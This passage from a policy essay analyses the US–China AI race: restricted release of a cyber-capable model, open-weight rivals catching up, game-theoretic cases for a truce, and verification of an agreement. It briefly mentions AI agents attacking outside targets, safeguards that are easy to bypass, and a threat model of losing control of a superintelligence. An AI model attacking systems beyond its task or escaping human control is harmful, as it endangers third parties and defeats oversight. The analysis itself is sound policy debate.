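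With these numbers, a limited release reduces exposure only if the selected defenders are responsible for at least 78 per cent of the flaws. If the safeguards stopped only half of all misuse, 29 per cent would be enough. The stronger a company's safeguards are, the more reason it has to give many defenders access quickly rather than limit access.

OpenAI has moved towards wider access. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders everywhere should have frontier models before attackers use such tools on a large scale. The company later committed $1 billion in subsidised access, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider access because it sells these models, but the example suggests that it has a point about including more defenders.

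### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It published a 244-page description without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a group that included Apple, Google and Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security.

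The programmer Simon Willison found the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. Mozilla soon used Mythos defensively, finding and fixing 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Claw Times, which cites Engadget.

OpenAI, another US company, was the first to come close to Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, also released in April, was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, and that AISI then concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models. By May OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 for general use, with separate access for approved security work, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. This shortened Anthropic's head start, but safeguards could still protect the public because criminals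 had to get past OpenAI's.

Most forecasts of when China would match the US model fell in the second half of 2026. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, said China would have a matching model before the end of the year (ChinaTalk, *China's Mythos Moment*). That month, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counted from April, his range runs from September to November, and AISI's July range from August to November.

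Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, after delaying it by two weeks for safety tests. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave the model to trusted partners and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. It released the weights later that month. In September Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts in its tests, against 14 per cent for Mythos. Anthropic also found GLM-5.3's safeguards fairly easy to bypass. The US standards agency NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems.

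On this evidence, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months before criminals could download a model nearly as good at writing attacks. That is the short end of AISI's range, but it was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws. GLM-5.3 may still be well behind Mythos at longer attacks, as it was behind Astra in Irregular's tests. Anthropic therefore still had some reason to keep the restriction after August, though by then it protected the public mainly from the abilities GLM-5.3 lacked.

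Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for longer than the four-month delay that Amodei described. He probably meant the delay before the first release of Fable in June, since Mythos Preview was still restricted in November. A company can therefore keep its most dangerous model from the public and still sell another one, which makes a long restriction much cheaper.

The next Chinese model to match a US one may not be open. In July, four ChinaTalk writers considered what would happen when a Chinese company built a model like Mythos. Three put the chance of a release with minimal intervention at 20, 35 and 45 per cent. The fourth thought the most likely outcome was a secret model for the government. GLM-5.3 was treated more mildly, with a short restricted period before Z.ai released the weights.

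Since then, Chinese developers have become more cautious. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. If other developers do the same, safeguards on US models could protect the public from criminals for longer than the US lead over China, though not from the Chinese government, which could still use the models at full strength.

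## The argument that racing defeats the purpose of the lead

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want the US to stay ahead so that it has time to be careful. Their critics doubt that a country can race for a lead and then use it for caution. Many of them would rather seek an agreement with China, and some argued for this soon after R1 appeared.

### A close race as a reason for a truce

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk). But Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if the two countries really were level, both had more reason to stop racing.

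In one thought experiment, the winner of a ten-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, when the opponent has all ten miles to go, should probably run. Two runners who start level should agree to call the race off if they can.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the leader is to win. Suppose each government values winning at 1, losing at −9 and a truce at 0. If the US wins with probability *p*, the expected value of racing is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is better than a truce only if *p* is above 90 per cent. In Gan's illustrative model, a leader has a 63 per cent chance of the prize with a seven-month lead and an 86 per cent chance with a two-year lead.

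| US chance of winning | Value of a truce to the US | Value of a truce to China |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 63% | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 86% | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 95% | −0.5 | 8.5 |

A close race gives the leader more reason to accept a truce, but it doesn't make the truce more valuable overall, because the two values always add up to 8. If R1 convinced Washington that the US had a 63 per cent chance of winning rather than 86 per cent, a truce became nearly seven times as valuable to the US.

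This result requires losing to be far worse than winning is good. If losing were worth −1, the US would prefer to race whenever its chance of winning was above 50 per cent. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt the stakes are so lopsided. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that new capabilities spread quickly. They say a lead therefore brings only temporary rewards unless the leader uses it to permanently cripple its rival. If they are right, the US needs a truce less but also has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

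Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race has "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. They answer that, if so, extra effort gains rivals the least when they are level. In Gan's model, by contrast, extra effort is worth most to a leader whose rival is level. The case for a truce holds either way, because one of two level rivals will lose however hard both try.

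In 2026 the US was ahead of China but not half a mile from the finish. Goldstein and Salib themselves doubted that R1 showed China had caught up. With a seven-month lead, the US would still gain something from a truce in this example, but less than China would.

The United States and China also need a way to stop racing. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. Both countries would get the laboratory's most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would gain a sudden military advantage. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier of AI, or each government would suspect the other of building something better in secret.

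By October 2026 one of the two, Salib, had turned to pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should threaten to sharply restrict trade to obtain a mutual one. This is hard to reconcile with the footrace analogy, because a runner who expected to lose and die would gladly accept second place in a cancelled race. If Salib is right about Beijing, its leaders either don't think losing would ruin them or expect to overtake the US later.

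### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs that motivate people to race for superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries, and the other is that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either belief, but they argue that anyone who holds both should expect the race to be disastrous.

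If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might prefer to attack US data centres and chip factories while it still could. In their view, the US could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- China has not noticed how important superintelligence is. But then the US has no rival to beat.
- The US can hide its progress. But a project this large uses too much energy, equipment and staff to stay secret.
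- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that neither country can spare time for safety.

This directly challenges the buffer argument, because a lead long enough to allow safety delays is also long enough to provoke China to attack. Better security doesn't help, because China has more reason to use force if it can't catch up by theft.

If the same beliefs are true, losing control of the system would also be more dangerous, because it could defeat every army. The system would have to improve faster than rivals could follow to give one state a decisive advantage, which would leave researchers very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of the US as easily as they could a foreign enemy, so a race meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the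 US.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does best by racing whatever its rival does. Here a state wants to race only if it expects the other to. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, it should hold back too when

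10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/9.

An 11 per cent chance of Chinese restraint would be enough for the US to hold back. But this depends heavily on how bad it is to win alone:

| Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| Above 10 | No rational state holds back unless it must |

Katzke and Futerman chose 2 to illustrate their argument. Amodei, who believes careful developers can make the risks very small, would presumably choose a much higher number. So people who agree about how far to trust China can still disagree about racing if they disagree about how dangerous an American victory would be.

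In another of their examples, the US thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, so it goes ahead. If an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent, the US would do better to hold back, even though some risk of cheating remained.

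The threat of war is the most doubtful part of the trap. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and recall that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

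A US lead may also be large enough to leave time for safety work but too small to provoke an attack. A country seven months behind, by measures that experts dispute, might still hope to catch up. That would allow the US a modest buffer, but not the overwhelming lead that some advocates want. The range of safe leads would probably shrink as superintelligence came closer.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also weakens the case for an American race, because the US would be taking risks to beat a country that does not appear to be racing. Katzke and Futerman criticize only a race to superintelligence, and they accept that the US could try to keep a general technological advantage without one.

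### A lead that Washington won't spend

Even if the US could safely acquire a large lead, it might never use it for safety delays. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how far ahead would be far enough, and she blames this more on anxiety than on Chinese capabilities. When tests show that China is behind, people point to another advantage that might let it catch up. She calls these arguments the "but China" bundle and thinks most of them mistake resources or ambitions for results.

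One argument is that researchers are returning to China, but Qian cites a study which found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. Another is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the US. But industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Some people also expect China's surveillance data to help it. Qian replies that companies in both countries train on much the same internet, where only about 1.1 per cent of content is in Chinese, and that raw data is of little use for the later stages of training.

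If she is right, a longer lead will not make Washington comfortable, because people who worry about electricity or talent will still worry when the US is 12 months ahead. Her evidence for this is thin, since it comes from conversations on one trip and not from a survey. Officials also have a reasonable motive to want a longer lead than before, since each month of it now represents more capability. But they could still say how large an advantage in capability would be enough.

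American officials have repeatedly cited China as a reason not to restrain AI. Arbel and Tokson collect several examples:

- The administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 said the US was in a race for "global dominance" and called for removing barriers to innovation.
- Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.
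- Vice President JD Vance warned that if the US paused for safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."
- Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI widely and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Democrats have used similar language. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind China in AI would fall behind everywhere. Industry groups used the argument to support a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

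Officials repeated the argument after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. Kumari reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold companies accountable for what they built but also said it was important to stay ahead.

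In these remarks, no speaker says how large a lead would be enough for them to accept a slowdown. In early 2025 officials could point to how close R1 seemed to US models, but they made the same argument when independent tests put China six to eight months behind. An official who wants dominance has no reason to stop at any particular lead.

Some of these officials argue that speed is the safer course. Hegseth considers falling behind more dangerous than badly aligned AI, though his remark contains no estimate of either risk. He would be right in Katzke and Futerman's example, where a Chinese project has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster and an American one has 10 per cent. But if hurrying raised the American project's risk to 25 per cent, holding back would be safer.

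The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI show that companies will give up at least a little time, so Qian's point applies better to the government than to companies.

### Years of slowdown and an agreement with China

Lifland thinks even a government willing to delay for safety would run out of time. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

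He gives no exact length. If the US needed to develop at half speed for five years, it would lose 30 months of progress. A seven-month lead would cover this only if Chinese companies lost at least 77 per cent as much progress as the US. A 24-month lead, the most that Anthropic hopes for in its *2028* paper, would be enough if they lost 20 per cent as much. The US would therefore have to achieve the largest lead anyone forecasts and use all of it.

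Amodei hopes for only one or two extra years, so he faces a smaller version of the same problem. The two men's main factual disagreement is about how much time safety work needs, and nobody knows how long alignment research will take.

Lifland recommends that the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. He would then have the US go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

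Lifland's opening pause would use up time that his fallback needs. If the US paused for six months of talks that then failed, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month, or to four if China had slowed half as much. Lifland might reply that China is unlikely to believe in American restraint without evidence, and that even a failed attempt is worth the lost time if no unilateral plan can make superintelligence safe.

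In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the technology's great benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In June 2025, his co-founder Jack Clark gave Congress a broader version of the argument about authoritarian states. Clark (2025) testified that AI built in authoritarian countries will be "imbued with authoritarianism" whatever its developers want, so the US has to prevail.

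Amodei wants talks with China but wants the US to keep its export controls during them. He also insists that governments take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS in September that the "toughest dilemma" for his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

Advocates of an agreement are more optimistic about verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Goldstein and Salib point out that the best models need large industrial facilities, and that the two countries would only have to monitor those models. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expect governments to check compliance by tracking computing power. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the US and the Soviet Union tested ways of monitoring nuclear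 treaties.

The first of these claims looks doubtful in 2026, because companies train and run commercial models on the same kinds of chips they use to develop more dangerous ones. Tracking computing power would reveal a large data centre more easily than what its chips were doing. A treaty would probably need inspectors inside companies, similar to the evaluators Amodei proposes, and both governments would have to admit them.

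A larger lead could make imperfect inspections easier to accept. Suppose both countries agree to develop at half speed, but China secretly continues at full speed and the US takes six months to notice. China gains three months. If the US had started seven months ahead, it would still lead by four months, but if the two had started level, it would be three months behind. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that the US should bargain from a strong position, as does the leverage that a strong position provides.

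However, the same lead gives the US less reason to sign a truce. In the footrace example, a two-year lead lowers a truce's value to the US from 2.7 to 0.4 and raises its value to China from 5.3 to 7.6. A growing lead might therefore make China willing to negotiate just as American leaders lost interest. The US would need to decide in advance what to offer, and officials who can't say how large a lead would be enough are unlikely to have done so.

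### Running faster or holding China back

Some of the objections apply more to some ways of enlarging the lead than to others. As Amodei argued in 2025, the US loses time for safety by speeding up, but not by holding China back.

| Objection | If the US runs faster | If the US restricts China |
|---|---|---|
| A wider lead makes the US less willing to accept a truce | Applies | Applies, but the US could offer to lift restrictions as part of a deal |
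| A clear lead invites an attack | Applies | Applies, and the restrictions may add to the hostility |
| Racing raises the risk of losing control | Applies at once | Applies only if the US later speeds up |
| Washington never spends the lead | Applies | Applies |
| Safety needs years, not months | Applies | Applies, though a lead of two years would help |

Developing AI faster could still help safety research. Suppose the US develops at one and a half times China's pace for a year and then stops for six months. Its lead grows from seven months to 13, then falls back to seven. Over those 18 months, it makes as much progress as it would have made at China's pace, but it leaves six months for safety work at the end, when researchers have more capable models to study. If Amodei is right to compare early models to bacteria, those later months may be worth more to safety researchers than earlier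 ones.

For this to work, the US must actually stop at the end, which Qian doubts. China must also not speed up, and Arbel and Tokson argue that a faster leader often makes its competitors speed up too. If Chinese companies sped up by half as much as the US, the lead would grow by only three months during the year, and the US could stop for only three months before its lead fell back to seven months.

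Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's "Race to the Top", which he thinks also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think getting other companies to adopt them is worth encouraging that race.

Amodei prefers restricting China. He supports limits on chips and distillation and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under US control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic describes keeping the lead as largely a matter of not helping China catch up.

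Brundage and Werner accept that export controls have slowed China but think it will eventually have very powerful AI anyway. This doesn't refute the buffer argument, whose advocates are trying to gain time, but it does mean the US should know how it will use the time before the controls lose their effect.

Brundage and Werner worry more about how Chinese leaders interpret the restrictions. If those leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, put the country's AI effort behind a single national champion or move against Taiwan sooner. Brundage and Werner therefore want the US to keep competing while assuring Beijing that it does not intend to undermine the Chinese government. This advice is consistent with the models in which a rival's enmity matters as much as the size of the lead.

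Amodei's language makes such an assurance harder to give. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". Falcucci accepts that export controls may be sound but thinks that putting them first gains material leverage while making a deal politically harder. He suggests stressing what both countries stand to lose.

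### How China has responded

Chinese state media treated Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper China Daily called the proposal and other US companies' support for it a "coordinated play" in response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

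That comparison is partly fair. Amodei's third step includes China, but in his second, democracies agree on standards among themselves. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order, so China could in principle join the talks before the democracies have settled everything.

Qi's article in the Global Times, another state newspaper, extends the accusation to the whole American debate. The Chinese experts he quotes say that executives who want to slow down and officials who oppose a moratorium share the goal of preserving US dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going.

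Two months later, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, so Ma was strictly wrong. But if Lifland is right that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Ma was nearly right. The accusation about dominance is also partly correct, since Amodei openly wants the largest possible US lead. That doesn't make his safety concerns a pretext. OpenAI's agents did attack outside targets, and the officials most committed to American dominance have opposed his plan. A theory that explains both support for a slowdown and opposition to it by the same motive is hard to test.

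The Chinese government was more restrained than the newspapers. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global AI governance, and called on all parties to develop AI for the good of humanity. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards and internet regulators want AI development monitored because AI might escape human control.

Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, says in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. If she is right, China may agree to rules about particular dangers more readily than to a limit on how fast its models improve. Beijing also defends two practices that Washington sees as dangerous or unfair.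 It treats releasing open-weight models as a geopolitical position and calls bans on distillation an unfair trading practice.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI, with the first exchange due in November. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. China Daily had attacked his first essay, but it said the planned dialogue offered opportunities for practical cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone.

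Neither the dialogue nor the hotline commits either government to slow down. Schaefer expects the talks to be difficult because the two governments start from different positions. The hotline could still help each country respond to an accident that began in the other, but only if they report accidents promptly. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, she expects that after a serious AI incident Beijing would close itself off before sharing what had happened.
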